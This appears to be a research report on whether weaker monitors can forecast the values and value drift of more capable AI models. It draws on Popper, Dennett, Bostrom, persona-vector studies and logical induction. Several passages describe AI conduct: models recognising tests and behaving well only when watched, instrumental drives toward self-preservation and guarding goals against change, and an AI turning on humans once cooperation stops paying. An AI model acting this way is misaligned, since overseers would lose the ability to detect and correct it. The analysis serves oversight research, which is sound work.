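Vingean uncertainty, in which the outcome is easier to foresee than the agent's next action, increases as the agent gets smarter. Yudkowsky illustrates it by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's legal moves in each position. The observer's forecast for any given turn is the same for both opponents, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could easily beat the random player. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, a move the observer had given a 1% chance, it has probably found a winning combination that the observer missed, whereas the same move by the random player is probably a blunder.

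The observer's confidence that Deep Blue will win can't come from the move forecasts, because these are the same for both opponents. It comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and that it is good at this. A monitor that has to forecast values doesn't have that knowledge. If $G$ stands for a possible goal and $o$ for an outcome, the observer's forecast is

$$P(o) = \sum_G P(G)\,P(o \mid G).$$

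As an agent becomes more capable, $P(o \mid G)$ approaches 1 for whatever outcome the goal favours, but this does not make the observer any surer of the goal itself, $P(G)$. Suppose the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a program is trying to win and a 20% chance that it is trying to lose. If the program achieves its goal 60% of the time and there are no draws, the observer should expect it to win with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. If it always achieves its goal, this probability rises to 0.8, and greater capability cannot raise it further. If the observer is wrong about the goal, greater capability also makes the unwanted outcome more likely.

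Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar objection in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI. They argue that appealing to an AI's goals doesn't avoid the need to predict its behaviour. If "goals" just summarise what the system tends to do, then knowing them already means having predicted its behaviour. If they are something the system learned in training, nobody can be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to seek out anything red, and might start painting the floor red if someone gives it paint. They grant that writing goals directly into the system would solve the problem, but see no prospect of building advanced AI that way.

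The objection is weaker against a monitor that measures values through past choices. Such a measure summarises past behaviour, which can still be good evidence about future behaviour if the model's values stay the same.

### Discoveries that change values

A model might revise its values because of something it discovers. For example, it might notice that two of its goals conflict, or come across an argument that one of them rests on a mistake. To forecast the change, a monitor would seemingly have to anticipate the discovery.

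The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that scientific methods can't predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He used this argument against theories, Marxism above all, that claim to predict the course of history. According to the outline in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, so scientific methods can't predict the course of history either, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also reports his more formal claim that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results, which resembles Wolpert's theorems.

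Popper was thinking of a society that tries to predict its own knowledge, so his limit applies however clever its members are. But a monitor predicts someone else's discoveries, and may have made them already. A chess teacher can foresee that a pupil will abandon a favourite opening, because the teacher knows the refutation the pupil will eventually find. The monitor therefore faces Popper's obstacle only with discoveries it can't make itself. This makes his argument a better reason to want an equally capable monitor than either irreducibility or Wolpert's theorems. However, even an equally capable monitor would give no warning unless it made the discovery before the model did.

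Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. Defining "future knowledge" as whatever we don't know yet doesn't show that any such knowledge exists. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

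This seems right as a point about logic, although the article concedes that past discoveries have often surprised everyone. If some discoveries would change a model's values and a weaker monitor couldn't make them, Popper's argument shows that the monitor can't spell them out in advance. The argument can't show that any such discoveries exist, which is a factual question whose answer may differ from one value to another.

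### An argument the monitor cannot find

Suppose a model screens loan applications and has three goals for the rule it uses. In every group of applicants, the rule should flag the same share of the people who will default. The same share of flagged people should really go on to default. And the rule should wrongly flag the same share of the people who would repay. Now take two groups of 100 applicants, with 80% as the target for each of the first two goals:

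| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged (80% of defaulters) | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone flagged (80% of them default) | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The rule meets the first two goals, so it cannot meet the third. Other targets lead to the same conflict when the groups default at different rates, except in special cases such as a rule that never flags anyone wrongly.

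Suppose the model will drop its third goal if it works this out, and otherwise keep it. Suppose also that the monitor can't work it out. (The arithmetic here is easy, but a real capability gap would involve a much harder argument.) The monitor reads months of transcripts in which the model defends all three goals, so it forecasts that the model will keep defending them. The forecast fails when the model does the calculation. More transcripts of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the model's earlier choices couldn't reflect a conflict it hadn't noticed.

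An obvious reply is that the monitor can put a probability on the discovery without making it. Suppose there are ten such models, and three of them find the argument before the forecast comes due. Five of the ten work on lending statistics, and the three are all among these five. Three monitors make forecasts:

| What the monitor takes into account | Probability of change | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
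| Only the models' past choices | 0 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| How often such models change | 0.3 for all ten | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| What each model works on | 0.6 for five, 0 for five | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The monitor given only the overall rate assigns better probabilities than the one that leaves out the possibility of change, but it can't identify which models will change. If the impossibility claim were true, no weaker monitor could do better. The monitor that uses each model's work does much better, even though it has never found the argument.

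A monitor can estimate the probabilities from earlier models if enough of those made comparable discoveries, but this method doesn't work for the first model that can find a particular kind of argument. The monitors in the example also knew which goal to watch. A monitor that expected some discovery to change some value, without knowing which, could give only a vague warning.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a different argument to reach a similar position. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple program could predict an AI's conclusions with certainty, the AI could run that program on itself and skip the weighing, so no such program can exist. They concede that this doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since people often predict their own decisions quite well. For example, a person can be fairly sure,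 without thinking hard about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

But they doubt that probabilities are good enough when the stakes are so high, and want forecasts with provable margins of error. They also cite a theorem from control theory that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that anything able to control an advanced AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and would need monitoring too. This doesn't seem to follow, because a monitor that only makes forecasts isn't regulating anything, and a model of a system can leave out most of the detail. The demand for known margins of error is harder to dismiss, especially when there are no earlier cases to estimate them from.

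### Forecasts with an "if"

Popper's argument doesn't rule out conditional predictions about what will happen if something else happens first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought natural science typically makes predictions of this kind. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and he thought human societies were neither.

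In the lending example, a conditional forecast might be that the model will give up its third goal if it comes to believe that the three conflict. The monitor can test this without having the proof, by telling a copy of the model that somebody has proved that the goals conflict and seeing which one the copy abandons. However, the copy may not believe an unsupported claim, and it may react differently to an argument it has worked out for itself. The monitor also has to think of the right conclusion to try, which is easier than finding the proof but not always possible.

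*Cognitive uncontainability* describes a case where this would be very hard. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can succeed by using facts we don't know, with strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them beforehand. The entry gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. They could understand cooling a house with river water, but without an explanation or a demonstration they wouldn't see why the machine should work. Similarly, a monitor might read the argument that is about to change a model's values and not see why it would persuade anyone, though the monitor could still observe that the argument had persuaded earlier copies.

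Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. If each of five successive models has been more honest than the last, a monitor that predicts the same of the sixth is assuming that whatever produced the improvement will continue. A new kind of discovery could stop it.

### Why values might shift with growing intelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI's preferences to change as it becomes smarter and starts to reflect on itself. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that researchers have no theory of how these changes would go, and so can't tell which present signs are dangerous. The page compares these researchers to OceanGate, a company that took customers to the wreck of the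 Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible and relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The comparison with OceanGate's submersible is a good argument for having a theory before relying on measurements. But it doesn't show that a monitor must be as smart as the model, because a hull has no intelligence. OceanGate had the readings but lacked a mature theory of what they meant. If the same is true of AI, the obstacle is a missing method, which supports the other-limits claim. A larger capability gap might make the theory harder to develop, but the comparison isn't evidence either way.

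The supplement's *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives a further reason, which is that small accidents in a self-modifying AI's thinking could decide which of its preferences win out. People often say something similar about a thought that changed their lives, that they might never have had it if something had interrupted them that day. If so, extra insight wouldn't help the monitor much, because even a brilliant monitor couldn't know which accidents would happen. It could, however, run many copies of the model and see how often each preference won.

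There may be some continuity between a model's current and future values, however. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that an AI will correct itself according to its current idea of what counts as a flaw. It offers this as a warning that the AI won't drift towards human values by default. But a monitor can also study the standards a model now uses to judge its own goals as evidence of how it will revise those goals, at least until it revises the standards too.

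*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a highly intelligent agent would not settle on one overriding goal. It claims that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility to adapt to changing circumstances. If so, a monitor shouldn't expect to find a final set of values to forecast. The comparison with evolution is only suggestive, though, because developers train AI models very differently from the way humans evolved.

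### Drift that takes no insight to foresee

Memory and reflection could also change a model's values in ways much more mundane than the discovery of a brilliant argument. Many AI agents keep notes between tasks and summarise them when they grow too long. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries lose detail, and how biases that build up in memory can lead an agent away from its original instructions. For example, a note that reads "the user prefers the cautious option, except when time is short" might become "the user prefers the cautious option" after several summaries, and later "always be cautious". A monitor much weaker than the agent could notice this change by reading the notes.

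The paper estimates such drift by converting the current memory and a reference version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring the distance between them. This could miss an important change that barely alters the text. In Herd's example, an agent decides that "people" includes some animals or AIs. One short note changes what the agent's main commitment covers, while the rest of its memory stays the same.

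An agent can also mislead itself. In a method called Reflexion, a model writes down why it failed at a task and reads this explanation before trying again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the method solved 91% of problems on a programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. According to the survey, however, a single wrong reflection can influence thousands of later decisions if the agent runs for weeks. Requiring the agent to cite specific episodes for each conclusion would reduce this risk. It would also help a monitor, which could check the cited episodes instead of having to reach the conclusion on its own.

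So far, experiments on self-modification have produced more errors of this kind than deep discoveries. Stroganov had a blind judge compare GPT-4o's self-written prompt before and after revision at 20 points in its longest run, and the judge couldn't tell the two apart at any of them. The judge rated GPT-5.1's revisions worse than the originals more often than better. The models had accepted these changes based on a single test conversation. Forecasting such revisions doesn't seem to require superhuman insight, though more capable models may well be better at improving themselves.

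When models edit their own values, the effects may also follow patterns. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave coding agents different value statements and compared their results on a programming benchmark. When the agents could also rewrite their values at every step, the spread in results shrank roughly threefold. Agents given openness, the best-performing value, did worse than before, and those given conservation, the worst, did better. A monitor could use a pattern like this without foreseeing any particular edit. But the finding concerns performance, and two agents can get similar scores while valuing different things.

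### Approving a successor

More hopefully, Vinge's Principle implies that an agent can approve a smarter successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. It has to do so on more abstract grounds, using reasoning that Arbital calls Vingean reflection. A developer about to release a model more capable than any available monitor is in much the same position.

This is sometimes easy. Suppose a chess program checks every move against the rules before playing it and discards any that are illegal. Anyone who understands the check can be sure that the program will never make an illegal move, without predicting a single one. If $a(s)$ is the move that the program makes in position $s$, they know that

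$$\text{for every } s,\quad a(s) \text{ is legal in } s,$$

even though they can't calculate $a(s)$ for most positions. Research on "tiling agents" looks for ways in which an agent could establish something similar about its successor's goals, so that each generation could trust the next.

Values are much harder to guarantee than legal moves, because nobody has a simple test for whether an action serves the right goals. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on goal preservation depend on idealised agents, and warns that guarantees for one improvement process must be rechecked once the system revises that process. It is still unknown whether goals persist over long series of updates.

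Without a proof, a developer has to rely on evidence, and small doubts add up. Suppose each revision has a 99.9% chance of preserving a model's goals, independently of the others. The chance that they survive 1,000 revisions is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Evidence that would be reassuring for a single update is therefore much too weak for a model that updates itself every hour. The risk is lower than calculated if later updates tend to correct earlier mistakes, and higher if one bad update makes the next more likely.

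A self-improving AI that cares about its present goals has the same problem. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AIs would threaten their unimproved originals just as smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans, so most AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. If so, self-improvement may be a less common source of unpredictable values than many people fear. But this depends on the AI recognising the danger, and Stroganov's models readily accepted barely tested changes to themselves, which isn't encouraging. Such caution also wouldn't prevent changes the AI doesn't choose, such as those caused by further training or errors in its memory.

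## The argument that a weaker monitor can be enough

An agent's values summarise a lot of behaviour in a short description. Knowing that someone cares about honesty helps predict thousands of their statements, including ones they haven't thought of yet. If the same is true of AI models, a monitor only has to forecast the short description of a model's values, rather than what the model will do in each situation. This could be much easier, especially if the description changes slowly.

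Measured utilities show roughly how short the description can be. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues showed their models can be paired in 124,750 ways. Their fitted utilities predict the choice in every pair from 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. To predict those choices a year ahead, a monitor could forecast changes in all 1,000 numbers, or in only the few that concern serious harm.

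### Predicting people without physics

The idea that a short description of beliefs and desires can replace an enormous calculation comes from the philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

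Dennett compares an Earthling who uses the intentional stance with a Martian who can track every particle. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone, ask whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that keeps the car from crashing at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

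This is a good reply to the argument from irreducibility, because the Earthling predicts as well as the Martian with a tiny fraction of the computation. It's a weaker reply to the argument from insight, because the Earthling is predicting people about as clever as he is, while a monitor may have to predict a model much cleverer than itself.

The intentional stance also gives only coarse predictions. Dennett admits it can't tell exactly which shares a trader will buy, though we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. He considers this a strength, because a prediction that ignores the details can support further predictions. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid Soviet agent. We could predict that the President would dismiss him, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the editorials, while nobody could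 predict this far ahead using physics or biology.

### Patterns with exceptions

Values don't predict behaviour perfectly, and in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers how many exceptions a pattern can have and still be real. He uses small pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the picture consists of regular stripes with a few stray dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot copy.

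We can work out how quickly exceptions use up this saving. If a share $q$ of the dots are wrong, at random places, then listing them takes at least about

$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

bits. That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 730 if 25% are wrong, and the full 900 if half are wrong, at which point there is no pattern left. With 25% wrong, the stripes barely shorten an exact copy, but anyone who knows about them can still predict each dot correctly three times out of four. A description of a model's values could be just as useful for forecasting even if it left many individual choices unexplained.

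A crude description can even be more useful than a detailed one. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds further regularities in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets. Similarly, a monitor that needs little compute and checks every training run may prevent more harm than a thorough one that developers can use on only a few.

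This approach is much less reassuring about rare and serious acts. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can count this as one of the errors he always expected, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

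Two descriptions of an AI model's values could likewise have the same Brier score over thousands of ordinary choices but disagree about whether the model would sabotage a safety test. A developer couldn't use the scores to decide which description to trust. Dennett grants that enough physical detail might have revealed Ella's decision earlier, but looking for that detail means giving up the intentional stance and most of the effort it saves. For an AI model, the equivalent would be examining its internal workings.

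*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's view of simple models as compressed records of fine detail. Forecasting also takes more than compression, because a description can summarise old choices well and still fail on new ones, as Ajayi and colleagues found when they changed the strength of the statements they gave to models. Dennett also accepts that the intentional stance gives no stable answer about people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves. A model that reverses its preferences after a slight rewording may be a similar case.

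### What the designers intended

To use the intentional stance, a monitor needs to know the model's goals. Dennett's rule is to start with the desires a system ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. This works well for people and most other mammals, but Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind need not have any of these as a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

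Bostrom thinks a model's goals can be predicted even though, according to the thesis, complete knowledge of its abilities would not reveal them. He gives three grounds for prediction: the competence of the designers, inheritance from an earlier mind, and reasons for action that agents with very different goals would share.

If designers can make a model stably pursue a chosen goal, then anyone who knows the goal can predict, even before the model exists, that it will pursue that goal. Greater intelligence only makes the model more resourceful in doing so. To make this prediction, a monitor has to know who is building the model, what they want it to do, and how reliably they can make it do that. The monitor can learn all of this without being as capable as the model.

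Emergent misalignment casts doubt on the developers' reliability. A monitor that assumes the developers will succeed will never predict value drift.

The monitor could instead base its forecast on the share of a laboratory's past training runs that made a model's values worse. As in the lending example, an overall rate can't identify which cases are dangerous. The laboratory may also train a more capable model with different methods, which could make its past failure rate a poor guide.

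### What a finished model inherits

Bostrom discusses inheritance in the context of human brain emulation. A digital copy of a person might have that person's motivations, and might keep some of them after somebody enhanced its intelligence. To forecast the enhanced copy's values, a monitor needs to know the original's values and how faithfully copying and enhancement preserve them. Bostrom urges caution because either process could easily corrupt the values.

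Developers build each finished language model from earlier, less capable versions of it. If those versions already contain the finished model's values, a monitor could study them before the capable model exists. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that corresponds to a character trait. They looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

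Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who either had the trait or had the opposite one. They asked what Alex would do in various situations and let the model continue the text. Another model judged the results, and the researchers kept only coherent texts that showed the intended character. They then subtracted the average activations for the opposite character, $\bar{h}^-$, from those for the character with the trait, $\bar{h}^+$:

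$$v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-.$$

To test whether $v$ affected the trait, they steered the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations as it wrote. The judge scored the trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even sooner, but the method didn't work on earlier versions of the model because they wrote too badly. The traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens (short pieces of text), whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

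These early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is still well above chance, since two random directions among thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity very close to 0. When the researchers added directions from early in pretraining to the finished assistant, it expressed the traits more strongly. Directions from later versions generally had a larger effect.

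This is encouraging for a weaker monitor, because a very incapable early version contained usable information about a much more capable model. The result mostly held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its finished assistant. Both models are small by current standards, so the study doesn't show whether early directions would work as well in the most capable ones.

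But a lasting direction is not a lasting value. A direction tells us that the model can represent a trait, whereas its values depend on how it behaves when nobody is steering it. If $h$ stands for the model's activations during ordinary use, the relevant quantity is something like the average of

$$\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

which measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Two models could share the same $v$ and differ greatly in this average. In one of the study's comparisons, answers without steering scored an average of only 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering raised this by 12.8 points. The direction was there all along, but the model rarely expressed the trait by itself.

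Later training can also change how strongly a model expresses a trait while leaving the direction usable. After pretraining, OLMo-3's developers trained it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally on tasks with checkable answers. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly during DPO. A monitor that only checked whether the directions still existed would have missed this change.

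The behaviour that a trait covers can also change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil texts by motive and found that sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure, became more common early in pretraining. So a monitor that used the name "evil" throughout would have described slightly different behaviour at different times.

To forecast the finished model's values from an early version, a monitor would therefore also need information about the remaining training. It could have predicted some of the drop in evil and sycophancy from the developers' plan to run a DPO stage alone, because developers design such stages to discourage harmful answers. Researchers already use persona vectors to flag training data that might change a model's character, which is closer to the forecast a monitor needs to make than showing that a direction survives training.

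### What almost any goal requires

Finally, Bostrom argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π and an agent that wants to cure diseases can both use more computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. Bostrom expects sufficiently intelligent agents to seek self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, and to protect their final goals from change. He calls this tendency instrumental convergence.

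Predicting a model's instrumental goals requires little knowledge of the model. The monitor has to know that the model pursues goals that extend into the future and is good at finding ways to achieve them. It also has to know roughly what situation the model is in. Bostrom thinks such predictions become more useful as an agent gets more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. If so, this part of forecasting gets easier as the capability gap between the model and the monitor widens.

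Even these predictions have exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for greater intelligence, and one that starts late may face competitors that already control all the available resources. Bostrom also warns that an agent's specific actions remain hard to predict, as Deep Blue's moves were.

The most serious limitation is that convergence tells us about means and leaves final goals open. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that a model has a benign final goal, $H$ that it has a harmful one, and $e$ some behaviour that the monitor observes. By Bayes' theorem,

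$$\frac{P(B\mid e)}{P(H\mid e)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(e\mid B)}{P(e\mid H)}.$$

The more goals an action would serve, the weaker it is as evidence of which goal a model has. Suppose the monitor is 90% confident that the goal is benign, and then sees the model trying to get more computing power. If a model with either goal would do this 95% of the time, the last fraction is 1, and the monitor should remain 90% confident.

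The same problem affects good behaviour. Bostrom points out that an AI that cares only about digits of π might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to calculate more of them. If it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, it would turn on us. Its final goal would not have changed, but a monitor that had measured its values in situations where cooperation served that goal would record a sudden change. To tell whether a model values human welfare or digits of π, the monitor needs situations in which the two goals lead to different choices. A model much smarter than its monitor might recognise those situations as tests and choose as if it valued human welfare, so a capability gap could be an obstacle here.

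Of the convergent means, protecting final goals is the most relevant to how an agent's values change over time. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This would make a highly capable agent's values unusually stable, which would help a weaker monitor that had managed to identify them.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

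- It could adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it.
- Others might have preferences about its goals, which it could want to satisfy or frustrate.
- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.
- It might drop a goal that rarely affects its decisions if storing it costs too much.

A monitor could look for circumstances like these without being able to work out everything the agent will do in them.

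The argument covers only final goals, and Bostrom expects agents to revise their other goals routinely as they learn. Those other goals can therefore still change through discovery, which is the kind of change Popper's argument is about. The lending model that gives up one of its three goals might have pursued it only as a means to treating applicants fairly, in which case its final goal hasn't changed. But a monitor may be unable to tell from the model's choices alone which of its goals are final. The argument also doesn't cover changes that the agent can't prevent, such as those caused by further training.

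### Probabilities for computations too slow to run

Suppose a monitor has a model's weights and all the data for the next training run, but not enough computing power to carry out the run in time. It has all the facts that determine the result but doesn't know the result. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this logical uncertainty, and contrast it with uncertainty about facts such as the result of a coin toss, which no amount of thinking can settle.

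Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation that hasn't been done. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of any statement as it is of the statements that imply it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner is that sure before doing the calculation.

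Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement $\phi$, including statements about what a program will output, has a share that pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability on day $n$, $P_n(\phi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a fast method and whose losses are limited can make unlimited profits from it. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the main theorem that, for any such process of proof, a computer program can produce probabilities that meet this condition.

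An invented example shows what the condition achieves. A monitor must forecast whether a model will choose a harmful option in each of a long series of scenarios, but can't run the model quickly enough to check. One scenario in five mentions a deadline. The model chooses the harmful option in half of those and never in the others, so its overall rate is 10%. The monitor has detected only the overall rate, so it offers every share at 10 cents.

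A trader could buy one share whenever a scenario mentions a deadline. Each share costs 10 cents and pays 50 cents on average, so after 1,000 of these scenarios the trader will be about \$400 ahead, and the profit will keep growing. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. Its prices must approach 50 cents for the scenarios with a deadline and zero for the others.

Now suppose that no fast method can predict which of the model's choices in the deadline scenarios will go wrong. The price then stays near 50 cents, because no trader can find a pattern to exploit. Similarly, a logical inductor with no efficient way to predict distant digits of π learns only the long-run frequency of 7s, so it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

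In the example, learning about deadlines improves the monitor's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05 and its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.94. It could reach a perfect score only by running the model or finding a further pattern. So a reasoner that can't reproduce a computation can still do much better than always predicting the overall rate, if the results follow a pattern simple enough for it to find.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2016) lists further results about logical inductors. If a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 30% to each claim in a series, and the share of claims that are true converges, it converges to about 30%. If a slow program always outputs a number between 0 and 9, a logical inductor learns to expect this long before it can check each case.

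A logical inductor can even handle claims that contradict its own forecast, like the earlier case of a model that misbehaves only when the forecast is below one half. On a series of such claims, its probabilities get extremely close to 50%, and no fast method can determine whether a given probability is slightly above or below. These forecasts would be well calibrated in the long run but useless as a warning.

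These guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor could be badly wrong about the first million claims and still satisfy the condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how long it takes to improve are poor. They also call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources so inefficiently. It proves that good probabilities don't always require running the computation, but not that a monitor with little compute could produce them before the next training run ends.

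The calibration result also requires the share of true claims to approach a stable value. If a model's rate of harmful choices keeps changing with no pattern the monitor can find, there is no stable frequency to learn, and past conversations would be a poor guide to future ones, however many the monitor had studied. The theory covers only logical uncertainty, so it can't make up for missing data or for conversations that haven't happened yet.

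A weaker monitor might therefore be able to forecast how often a model will misbehave and in what kinds of situation, if it has seen enough comparable cases and the pattern lasts. If a more capable model makes its choices for subtler reasons, more of them will be unpredictable to the monitor, and its forecasts will move back towards the overall rate. This would fit the decay claim better than the impossibility claim, because the monitor would lose accuracy gradually and could still forecast the overall rate.

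Even the rate of an act is hard to learn when the act is rare. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 cases, the monitor needs about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of observing it at least once. With fewer cases, it has to estimate the rate from more common misbehaviour that is assumed to have the same cause.

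## Whether a failing monitor lacks information, computing power or method

A developer whose monitor forecasts badly could give it more evidence or computing power, replace it with a more capable model, or change its instructions. Which change helps depends on why the forecasts are bad. The evidence the monitor sees today may not distinguish a model whose values will change from one whose values won't. If it does, finding the difference may take more computing power or skill than the monitor has. Or the monitor may be able to find the difference easily but not look for it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates causes like these for monitors that read language models' output, and the same calculation works for forecasts.

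### A limit on every monitor

Xu considers a service that answers requests from several customers who shouldn't see each other's data. A monitor reads one transcript and either approves or blocks it. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution over transcripts when nothing has leaked, and $P_1$ the distribution when the answer contains another customer's data. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of transcripts:

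$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A\,\big|P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big|.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no transcript can occur under both. Xu shows that the balanced accuracy of any monitor, written BA, obeys

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. It correctly approves a clean transcript with probability $P_0(A)$ and correctly blocks a leaking one with probability $1-P_1(A)$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

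$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big].$$

By definition, the last bracket can't be larger than TV. A randomized monitor is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it can't do better than the best of them. The monitor that approves exactly those transcripts that are more probable under $P_0$ than under $P_1$ reaches the limit.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor chooses $A$, so the limit is the same for a short program and a superintelligence. Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a classical result and claims only its use as new.

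Xu doesn't discuss forecasts of values, and applying the bound to them is this report's own step. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what a monitor can observe today about models whose values will hold until the forecast comes due, and let $P_1$ be the same for models whose values will drift. The observation can be anything available now, such as test answers, training data or internal activity. Suppose that it is a single reading with these invented frequencies:

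| Reading today | Models whose values will hold | Models whose values will drift |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

The largest difference is 0.4, for low readings, so no monitor with only this reading can exceed a balanced accuracy of 70%. A monitor that flags only high readings reaches that limit, because it clears 90% of the models that will hold and catches 50% of those that will drift. Paying for a more capable monitor with the same reading would therefore not improve balanced accuracy.

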